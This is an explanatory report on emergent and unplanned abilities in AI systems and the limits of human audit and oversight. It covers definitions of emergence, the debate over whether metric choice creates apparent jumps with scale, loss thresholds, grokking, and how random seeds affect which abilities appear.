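# Unforeseen abilities in specialised AI systems that people cannot fully check: the evidence and what it means for oversight

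## What "emergent" and "beyond human audit" mean

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems specialise in a single field, such as reading X-rays, predicting the shapes of proteins, playing the board game Go or helping to design machinery. Sometimes such a system can do something that its developers did not plan. In some cases, experts in the field cannot do the same thing, or cannot tell whether the system has done it correctly. Writers tend to call the ability "emergent" and the system "beyond human audit". Each phrase covers several situations, some much more worrying than others.

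### How training produces abilities that nobody wrote

A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote. Most current AI systems instead use a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the weights start out random, and an automatic procedure, rather than a person, then sets them.

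Suppose a team wants a network to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays and has images that doctors have already labelled. The network takes an image and outputs a probability that the patient has pneumonia. A formula compares this with the doctor's label to compute the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the data. One common formula is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 50%, 0.11 if it is 90%, and 0.01 if it is 99%. The training procedure works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, shifts each weight a little in whichever direction lowers it, and moves on to the next images. After enough rounds, the network gives high probabilities to the right labels, though no line of code describes what pneumonia looks like. The *International AI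 Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that early layers of an image network typically respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces or objects.

The labels can come from the data instead of from people. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes this as self-supervised training. For example, developers hide a word in a sentence and train the network to predict it. Because nobody has to label the data, the training set can be enormous. This kind of training can also produce abilities that nobody planned. Given the words "The train left Leeds at 9.40, took 35 minutes and arrived at", a network that can add 35 minutes to 9.40 will predict the next words better than one that cannot. The training procedure only adjusts the weights to lower the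 loss, so it pushes them towards doing the addition even though no developer specified arithmetic as a goal.

The same process can also teach a network a shortcut, which is a pattern that yields right answers on the test data for a reason unrelated to the intended task. For example, if the hospital used a portable machine to X-ray its sickest patients, a network can lower its loss by recognising the machine.

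A model's scale is its size, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it. Language models learn to predict text, and their loss, a measure of prediction error, falls smoothly and predictably as scale grows. Most users care more about whether the model can add, translate or diagnose. Developers test this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and a metric, which is the rule for turning the model's outputs into a score. The choice of metric can change the score. For example, if a model gives 812 as the sum of 417 and 385, its answer scores zero under a metric that requires the exact answer (802), but two thirds under one that counts correct digits.

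### Specialised systems and general models

A specialised system is an AI system trained for one field or task. The usual example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates AlphaGo on a scale where "competent" means better than half of all people and "superhuman" means better than everyone. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else.

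A general model can also have one very strong skill. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that current AI models are superhuman in many respects but fall short on generality. A chatbot that beats most mathematicians at some kind of integral is still a general model, because its training also covered recipes and case law. Unplanned abilities are easier to recognise in a specialised system such as an X-ray reader, because its developers have a short list of things it should do, while a chatbot's developers never had a complete list.

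The distinction between specialised and general-purpose systems is less clear in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and Evo 2, a model of DNA, as general-purpose because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. By their training data, both are specialised, since each learned from the data of one science.

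### From "More Is Different" to language models

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the word "emergent" to the writer George Henry Lewes in 1877, but the modern idea owes most to the physicist Anderson. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could start from them and reconstruct everything else. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, for 30 years before anyone managed to explain it. Anderson argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

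Emergence need not be sudden. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, treats novelty as the defining feature of an emergent property, as when a lump of gold is shiny but a single gold atom is not. Physicists have linked emergence to many other features, including unpredictability and discontinuity, but McKenzie finds that nobody has established whether any of these is necessary or sufficient. Anderson wrote about mathematically sharp transitions, but as one way in which large systems come to differ from their parts.

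In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield proposed that memory could arise in neural networks as a collective property of many simple connected units. The present usage of "emergent" in AI developed between August 2021 and June 2022. Bommasani and colleagues called behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their example was GPT-3, a language model that could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, an ability its developers had neither trained for nor anticipated. By this standard, nearly everything a neural network does is emergent. CSET accepts this consequence, saying that what a new model can do is "discovered, not designed".

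Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, replied that this definition better fits self-organising systems. He preferred to use "emergence" for cases where a change in quantity produces a qualitative change in behaviour, such as ice melting when it warms. His 2022 essay, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, reserved the term "phase transition" for sharp changes. For example, a small amount of uranium does little, but enough of it in one place sustains a chain reaction. He also counted some gradual changes as emergence, such as the specialisation of labour in a growing society.

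In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) adapted Steinhardt's definition and tied it to scale, calling an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They add that extending the trend from small models could not have predicted the ability, and that performance stays near random up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. CSET points out that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument needs both. Read literally, the definition would cover the skills a professional basketball player has now but lacked at age five.

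Usage has drifted further since. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* doesn't mention model size and defines emergent capabilities as those that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, found at least four meanings in use. One, a property the model learned from its training data, is nearly the opposite of another, a property nobody explicitly trained it to have.

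Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would drop most of these uses. They argue that emergence, in the study of complex systems, requires a new and shorter description that still predicts what the system does. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts a flow from bulk properties such as pressure without tracking molecules. For a neural network, this means finding a simplified mechanism inside it, which a graph of test scores cannot provide. Berti and colleagues adopt this demanding standard but concede that most of the 137 abilities in the catalogue by Wei and colleagues remain untested against it. Their survey also leaves out protein models and game-playing systems, so its findings may not carry over to specialised systems.

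### Three senses that come apart

When judging actual cases, it is more useful to split "emergent" into three properties, each of which can occur without the others. The examples here are invented.

Sharp emergence is an ability that smaller models lack and that appears abruptly as scale grows. A company trains ever larger models to multiply four-digit numbers. The small ones get no answers right, and the next size up gets nine in ten. Multiplication was the whole purpose, and an engineer had announced the jump in advance, having watched the models' errors on individual digits fall at a steady rate. So the ability came abruptly and surprised nobody. (Some researchers go further and argue that the choice of metric creates such jumps.)

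Unpredicted emergence is the appearance of an ability that nobody forecast, or could have forecast, from earlier models. Suppose a weather service trains models to warn of hail from radar images. The first four versions do no better than guessing, and the service's statisticians expect the same of the next six. But the fifth does very slightly better than chance, the sixth a little better again, and by the tenth the warnings are useful. The statisticians failed to predict this ability, even though it improved gradually and the models were trained for it.

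An undesigned ability is one that the developers neither trained for directly nor expected, whether it appeared abruptly or gradually. For example, a firm might build a system to transcribe telephone calls and find that it can also tell which region a caller grew up in. A linguist outside the firm might have tested every earlier version, seen this ability improve by the same small amount each time, and correctly forecast its level in the newest one. The ability would still be undesigned, because the firm neither trained for it directly nor expected it.

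Whether an ability is undesigned therefore depends partly on what the developers knew, as Rogers and Luccioni stress. They distinguish abilities for which the training data held no evidence from abilities for which it held evidence that the developers had not noticed. They knew of no demonstrated case of the first kind in language models, since nobody had a method for tracing an output back through so much text. They find the second kind unremarkable. A chatbot that produces plausible chess moves, for example, has had plenty of published games to learn from. The second kind is harder to dismiss in specialised systems. If a model learns to detect something in retinal photographs that eye doctors did not know was visible there, the evidence was in the data, but no person had known about it.

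Undesigned abilities cause testers the most trouble because there is no benchmark for an ability that nobody thought of. A jump in a known skill will show up the next time testers run the benchmark for it.

### Audit and oversight

An audit is a structured examination of what a system can do, how it behaves and whether it is fit for its use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set beforehand. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, consider such a definition too narrow while the standards are still being developed, and they also count tests for dangerous capabilities as auditing. In their scheme, auditors examine the system, its security, its deployment, the design of its training and the governance around it. Undesigned abilities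 are another reason to prefer the wider definition, because people don't write standards for abilities they don't know about.

Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it tends to do. A chatbot may be able to produce harmful instructions but usually refuse to. An examiner who watches only ordinary use will see the refusals but miss the ability.

Oversight is people's continuing power to notice, judge and correct what a system does. Suppose a hospital audits its X-ray reader in March and correctly passes it. In June a new scanner produces slightly darker images, and the reader's error rate doubles. Oversight requires someone to notice the errors in June, work out that the reader is at fault, and have the authority to switch it off. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that auditing has to cover a system's entire lifecycle, because a fixed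 benchmark score gives only a limited view of a system whose data and users keep changing.

Many organisations rely on a "human in the loop", someone who reviews and approves each action before it takes effect. This does not guarantee oversight, because a reviewer who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones still has formal authority but may well approve everything. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny.

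### Performance, judgement and explanation

"Beyond human audit" sounds like a single barrier. In practice people mean one of three things by it, and they have different consequences.

A system is beyond human *performance* when people cannot do the task, or cannot do it nearly as fast or as well. A pocket calculator finds the square root of a ten-digit number faster than any person. Machines have outdone people at arithmetic for over a century, as Krakauer and colleagues remark, using functions that engineers built in deliberately. Anyone who doubts the calculator's answer can multiply it by itself, and a textbook explains the method, so this gap alone does no harm. The gap is more interesting when the method is also unfamiliar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates AlphaFold above the most capable scientists at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence,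 and notes that many superhuman systems appear to work quite differently from people.

A system is beyond human *explanation* when people cannot say how it reached its outputs. This can happen with even the easiest tasks. A child can tell cats from dogs in photographs and can mark a network's answers, but nobody can trace one of those answers through millions of weights and find the sort of reason a person would give. Lack of explanation need not prevent checking. If a network predicts frost in an orchard and no one knows why, the grower can still check the prediction with a thermometer at dawn. But the grower has to decide at midnight whether to light the heaters, and can then judge the prediction only by the network's record on earlier nights. That record is less reliable as a guide if tonight's weather is unlike the weather on any of those nights.

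A system is beyond human *judgement* when people cannot tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. This can be true even of a simple system that people fully understand. For example, an engineer can write a one-page formula for how long a sealed container of nuclear waste will stay intact, work it through by hand and explain every term. If the formula predicts 9,000 years, nobody now living will find out whether that is correct.

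A good score can also hide a gap in judgement. Testers usually score a medical system against answers written by people, such as a panel of radiologists. The system is then marked wrong if it finds a tumour that the panel missed, and marked right if it makes the same mistake as the panel. The score therefore measures agreement with the panel, which is a fair stand-in for accuracy only while the panel is the better judge.

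Of the three gaps, this one weakens an audit the most. Examiners can test an unexplained system against outcomes and a superhuman one against measurements, but both tests require some way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Often examiners have only a partial way to do this, because they can check just some of the outputs, check all of them late, or check a few at great expense.

When a specialised system appears to have gained an unplanned ability, is the ability real, or does the appearance come from a shortcut or the choice of scoring method? If the ability is real, what can people still check, and can they check it soon enough to act on what they find?

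## Sudden jumps with scale and the argument that metrics create them

Developers of language models often train a family of them that share a design and differ mainly in size. Researchers give every model in the family the same test and plot the scores against scale. On many tests the scores rise steadily, but between 2020 and 2022 researchers also found tests on which several models in a row did no better than guessing and the next larger one did far better. These results are the original evidence for sharp emergence. However, the models may have been improving steadily all along, in a way the scoring rule hid.

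### The curves of 2022

The first famous example of a sudden jump with scale was in addition. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, scores on multi-digit addition stay at about the level of guessing from 100 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), then jump. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, produced many more such jumps. The BIG-Bench team called the pattern "breakthrough" behaviour, and other researchers compared it to water freezing, as Quanta Magazine reported.

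Wei and colleagues compared eight of the curves, measuring scale mainly by the number of operations used in training. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored near zero until about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. LaMDA therefore needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3, so arithmetic does not appear at a fixed scale. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because its training data was better.

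The most striking of the eight concerns Word in Context, a test of whether a model can identify the intended meaning of a word. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. Because scores had stayed flat as the models grew, GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was at fault and proposed trying a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a larger model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance, which showed that GPT-3's developers had been wrong about what would raise the score.

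By the end of 2022, Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* had listed 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 subjects from an exam-style benchmark called MMLU, seven tasks from individual papers and 12 prompting strategies that help only large models. One of these strategies is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

The list is weaker evidence of suddenness than its length suggests. Of the 51 MMLU subjects, 44 are listed as emerging in the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and the next smaller version has 7 billion. Nobody tested a model in between, so a steep but steady climb would look the same as a jump. The BIG-Bench entries also depend on human judgement, because two of the paper's authors sorted 210 tasks by hand. They acknowledge that "near-random" is potentially subjective. Their appendix lists a periodic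 table task as improving smoothly, but the same paper plots it elsewhere as an example of emergence.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), gave the deflating explanation a mathematical form. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. For illustration, they assume that the smooth fall in the average loss per token follows a power law:

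loss = (*N*/*c*)ᵃ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant, and *a* is a negative constant, so the loss shrinks as *N* grows. The loss on a token is also −log *p*, with *p* now the probability of the correct token. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)ᵃ)

As *N* grows, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and *p* climbs towards 1, with no sudden step anywhere.

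Now suppose that the correct answer is *L* tokens long and that the tester uses exact match, a metric that gives one point for a perfect answer and nothing for any other. If an error on one token makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a perfect answer is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

The tester could instead use edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to change, insert or delete to correct the answer. If the model writes the right number of tokens, the expected distance is simply the expected number of wrong ones:

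edit distance ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

Exact match multiplies the token probabilities together, while edit distance adds up the errors. The difference is large even for quite short answers. Take *L* = 10 and four models of increasing size:

| Chance of getting each token right (*p*) | Exact-match accuracy (*p*¹⁰) | Expected wrong tokens | Expected perfect answers in a 200-item test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.2 |
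| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 181 |

Between the first model and the second, errors fall from five per answer to two, the largest drop in the table, but accuracy rises by only 11 percentage points. Between the third and the fourth, errors fall by less than one per answer, but accuracy rises by 55 points. Someone who saw only the accuracy column would think most of the progress came at the end.

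The size of the test makes this worse. A 200-item test can measure success rates only in steps of 0.5%. The weakest model's true rate is about 0.1%, so it has roughly an 82% chance of getting nothing right. The tester would then record a zero and might well report that the model lacks the ability. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one perfect answer, the tester would need about 3,000 items. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test and compare it to estimating a coin's chance of heads from a few flips. After two flips, the only possible estimates are 0%, 50% and 100%.

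Large gaps between model sizes can also make improvement look sudden. If a company had trained only the first and last models in the table, its graph would go from zero to 90% in one step.

Multiple-choice tests need a slightly different explanation, because the answer may be a single token. A model usually scores a point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Suppose four successive models give the correct answer to a two-option question probabilities of 44%, 48%, 52% and 56%. They score 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves with each model, from 0.31 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19 (lower is better). If the answers to many questions in a test change from wrong to right at about the same model size, the total score jumps.

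### Rescoring GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

If the explanation is right, rescoring the same outputs with a smoother metric should remove the jump, and so should a bigger test. Schaeffer and colleagues checked both predictions on the four models in the GPT-3 family that OpenAI offered to outside users. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance jumped with model size when the answer was four or five digits long, but under edit distance the same outputs improved steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*ᴸ implies.

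This is good evidence that the small models had been making progress that nobody had recorded, but weaker evidence that the progress was perfectly smooth. The curve has only four points, and the two largest models, with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, differ 26-fold in size, so there could be a bend that the data don't show.

For most other model families, the researchers had access only to published scores, so they asked whether claimed jumps depend on the task or the metric. They used, among other tools, a BIG-Bench score that divides the total change across a family by the typical change from one model to the next. A family that scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 gets 4, and one that scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 gets 49. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence on this measure. In the hand-labelled data behind Wei's list, four metrics did, and two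 of them, exact match and the multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks those two metrics scored. If they scored most of them, much of the clustering would follow from how widely they were used. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, so a real jump could have appeared under the others too. They also suggest that some jumps may be due to chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give tens of thousands of curves to look through (the paper says about a million, but the product is 88,000).

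LaMDA was an exception, because BIG-Bench had published the model's outputs. The researchers used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, and the jumps disappeared.

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create abrupt jumps through the choice of metric in vision models, where they knew of no reports of such jumps. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead used a metric they had devised, the share of images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly for some cutoffs. They got similar curves from networks that read handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly. A network that is right 90% of the time on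 single digits is right on all of a set of ten only about 35% of the time. These experiments prove that a choice of metric can create a jump, but only the GPT-3 and LaMDA rescoring addresses whether it created any particular published jump.

### Where the explanation is weak

The formula *p*ᴸ assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is not true, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves. The assumption matters because if errors clustered completely, so that a model got either every token of an answer right or every token wrong, its accuracy would be *p* itself. The four models in the table would then score 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, with no late surge. The expected number of wrong tokens would stay the same, because expected values add whether or not the errors are related.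 Real errors fall between independence and complete clustering. When a model adds numbers, for instance, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. The geometric decline that the researchers found in GPT-3's accuracy suggests that independence is a fair approximation for those two arithmetic tasks, but it is little evidence about the other tasks on the list.

A second assumption is that the loss on the task itself falls smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already examined this in 2022 on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jump. On all six, the loss improved with size among the small models while their scores stayed near chance, as the metric explanation predicts. But on the three tasks where the model had to write its own answer, the loss curve also bent where the scores jumped. For one of these, turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent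 abilities* describes a large kink in the loss, which exact-match scoring cannot have caused because the loss is calculated without it.

Their results on three multiple-choice tasks cast some doubt on the LaMDA rescoring as well. As the models grew, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options at first moved together, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two separated only at a certain size, and accuracy then rose. A smooth metric can improve as the probabilities become less extreme, even if the model has learned nothing about which option is right. For example, a model that chooses between two options with 95% confidence and is wrong half the time has an average Brier score of about 0.45, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 50% scores 0.25, though it is no better at picking the answer. So steady improvement in the Brier score need not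 mean steady progress towards the ability being tested.

The two sides also disagree about partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three writing tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench offers for them, including several that give partial credit, and the jump appeared every time. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some partial-credit metrics can also change abruptly when the error rate changes slightly. BLEU, a machine-translation metric, compares runs of one, two, three and four words and takes a geometric mean, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. A perfect three-word answer scores zero because it has no run of four words. Their simulations show that ROUGE-L-Sum, another common metric, also drops steeply when the error rate rises slightly. This is a fair objection to those two metrics, but it does not explain the kink in the loss.

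### Exact success is often what people want

Wei's main reply is to accept much of the mathematics but dispute its importance. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit, and any scheme for doing so would be arbitrary. For many tasks, researchers want to improve exact success. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute concerns what a metric shows about mastery of a task as well as the metric's mathematical form.

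The table shows how both sides can be right. A bank clerk who needs ten-token account numbers would find the first model useless and the fourth mostly reliable. That change in usefulness is real, but it does not show that anything abrupt happened inside the models. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for such a change in usefulness. They say that the best metric depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds.

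Wei would welcome a smooth metric that predicted when exact success would arrive, but had seen no substantial evidence of one. In the 2022 analysis, the loss was improving before the jump, but nobody could use it to predict where the jump would come. Wei also answers two objections to the graphs. The first is that they plot scale on a logarithmic axis, which compresses large differences in size. Wei redrew the arithmetic curve on a linear axis, and the spike remained. The second is that a model family with enough intermediate sizes would show a continuous curve. Wei grants that this is reasonable in theory, but replies that if the curve stayed flat and then rose, extrapolating from the flat part would still not predict the rise.

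Wei points out that performance on certain tasks gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The metric explanation also fits these curves badly. The formula *p*ᴸ cannot produce them, because accuracy must rise whenever *p* does. Something about how the models approach the task must change with size.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a way to detect small improvements while still measuring exact success. Like Wei, they object that a substitute metric gives too little information about the one people care about. They let a model attempt the same question until it succeeds, up to 100,000 times, and estimate its success rate from the number of attempts. If it needs 50,000 attempts to succeed once, the estimate is 1 in 50,000, whereas an ordinary test would record zero.

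Hu and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, all very small by the standards of Wei's list, and tested them on tasks that included naming a film from a string of emoji. On Wei's list, the ability to do this task first appears in a PaLM model more than 25 times as large as their biggest. Using repeated sampling, they found that their 2.4-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.26% of the time, close to the 0.24% predicted by a trend fitted to the smaller models. For this task at least, part of the curve looked flat because the test was too coarse to detect such low success rates.

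Their method works only where blind guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option test, guessing gets 25%, and repeated attempts cannot separate a lucky guess from a small amount of skill. Larger tests help, but slowly. With 200 questions, chance alone moves the score by about three percentage points either way, so a model with a true rate of 27% looks like one that is guessing. A two-point advantage would reach twice the typical random error only with nearly 1,900 questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, supplies 51 of the 137 entries on Wei's list, so for a large part of the list neither this method nor the GPT-3 retest can show whether small models had any of the ability.

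Hu and colleagues also found a pattern that compounding errors do not explain. If accuracy is *p*ᴸ and *p* follows the power law, plotting log(−log accuracy) against log *N* gives a straight line. They prove that when the steps of a task improve at different speeds, the line bends so that progress slows, because the hardest step eventually limits progress on the whole task. On five of eight tasks built around unusual patterns in the prompt, the line bent the other way, and progress sped up as the models grew. They suggest that a large model contains more than one internal mechanism for the task and that a faster-improving one takes over. They call their own test of this idea superficial, and each task had only 20 questions. The curves were also gradual, so they do not support a sudden switch, but they do show that a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate.

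### What the argument refutes

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden jump in exact-match scores is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden jump in a model's ability. In the most cited example, GPT-3's arithmetic, the small models were more capable than their scores indicated, and much of the apparent suddenness came from the metric and the size of the test. Anyone who now claims that an ability emerges sharply has to show that the jump still appears with a smoother metric and a larger test.

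Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and their paper acknowledges that they did not show all jumps to be illusions. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from their own university, includes a bolder claim. It quotes Schaeffer as saying that if human-level general AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The experiments do not support such a broad forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures.

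The argument about metrics has no bearing on whether models have undesigned abilities. Krakauer and colleagues give analogical and legal reasoning as examples of such abilities from the literature. Rescoring GPT-3's sums by edit distance changes the shape of a graph, but it is still true that nobody explicitly trained GPT-3 to add. Smooth metrics also help only with abilities that someone has thought to test, because a tester has to set some sums before measuring edit distance on addition.

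## What remains of emergence under smooth metrics, and whether it can be forecast

Smooth metrics and larger tests remove some of the published jumps, but not all. Researchers have also found abrupt changes in continuous measures, inside networks during training, and between copies of one model that started from different random weights. These findings matter for predicting what a larger model will be able to do before it is trained.

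### Abilities that appear only below a certain loss

Graphs of emergence usually plot scores against model size or training computation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, instead plotted them against pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token of the training text. Model size can be a misleading measure because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a large one trained on little. For example, LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation and less than a tenth of the parameters.

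The team trained more than 30 language models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same text and the same basic design. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and a set of maths word problems in both English and Chinese translation. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

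The bend remained under smooth metrics. On the two exam benchmarks, the probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but as with LaMDA, that can happen when models merely become less confident. Before the threshold, no model beat 0.75, the Brier score (summed over all four options) for giving each option a 25% probability.

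A threshold in loss produces a threshold in size, even though the loss itself falls smoothly. With the amount of training text fixed, the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters roughly follows

*L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)ᵇ

where *L*∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and *N*₀ and *b* are positive constants. If an ability appears only when the loss is below some value *η*, the model needs

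(*N*₀/*N*)ᵇ < *η* − *L*∞

The left side shrinks steadily as *N* grows, so the condition holds beyond a single size. With the invented values *L*∞ = 1.7, *η* = 2.2, *b* = 0.5 and *N*₀ = one billion, the ability appears at four billion parameters. More training text lowers the loss, so the ability appears in smaller models. This helps explain why abilities appeared at different sizes in different model families.

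Du and colleagues found that scores start to improve sharply once the loss falls below 2.2, but then climb gradually. The evidence is weaker for the word problems than for the exams, because the team scored the word problems only by exact match, and compounding errors could explain why those curves look flat at first. The 2.2 threshold is meaningful only for this set of models, since the loss depends on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and add that larger models will not necessarily show further thresholds.

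It is also unclear why some abilities appear late. The suggestion that models first have to learn the multiple-choice format does not fit their results on RACE, a reading test with a format much like MMLU's, where they improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU scores improve later because the test is harder, since it requires specialist knowledge, while RACE questions are about a passage in the prompt.

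### Grokking

A network can also change abruptly during training, even though its size stays the same. In 2022, Power and colleagues described an extreme case called grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has learned its training examples. The usual demonstration uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and keep the rest for testing. The network soon gets every training sum right but does no better than chance on the test sums. Many training steps later, its test accuracy rises sharply.

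The choice of metric does not explain this jump, because the loss on the test sums, a continuous measure, also drops sharply. Barez and colleagues recount how Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network adds by means of trigonometric identities, in effect turning numbers into angles around a circle. This let them define progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change smoothly as a mechanism forms, and apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. The general method had been growing throughout the long plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped when the general method was complete and training had removed the memorised answers.

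Later work explained why the general method replaces memorisation. Grokking experiments typically use weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorising sums does to produce equally confident answers. Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict that a network can lose the general method again ("ungrokking") or acquire it only in part ("semi-grokking"), and they then observed both effects.

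Nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments carry over to language models, which train on far more data and usually go over it far fewer times. However, Chen and colleagues found a similar order of events in a model trained to fill in missing words, where internal patterns that track sentence structure formed before scores on a grammar test rose. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement.

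A model's average loss gives little sign of whether it learned any one ability abruptly or smoothly. Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Michaud and colleagues in which a model learns many separate skills, each possibly abruptly. The model learns them at different times because some come up far more often in the data than others, so the loss falls in thousands of small steps that together form a smooth curve.

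### The same model trained hundreds of times

Chance also affects what a network learns. A random seed is a number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 changed the result as much as redrawing all of them. Training a large model is so expensive that developers usually train only one of each size, so the published curves cannot show how much another seed would have changed them.

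Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used networks small enough to train hundreds of times. For an addition task, they trained 200 networks of each size, identical except for the random seed. They trained the networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. To make this feasible, they had the networks output answers backwards and added hints marking each digit's position. For a counting task, they used 250 seeds per size, training on sequences of up to 30 items and testing on sequences of 60.

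At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sequences and one that largely had not. As size increased, more of them landed in the successful group. An invented example shows how this can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose that failed runs score 5% and successful runs 90%, and two companies each train one model of each size:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Company A's model | Company B's model |
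|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

The average score rises by 17 points at every step, but each company sees a jump from 5% to 90%, and the size at which it happens differs between companies. With these chances, 57% of companies would see one clean jump, and nearly all the rest would see scores that jump and then fall back.

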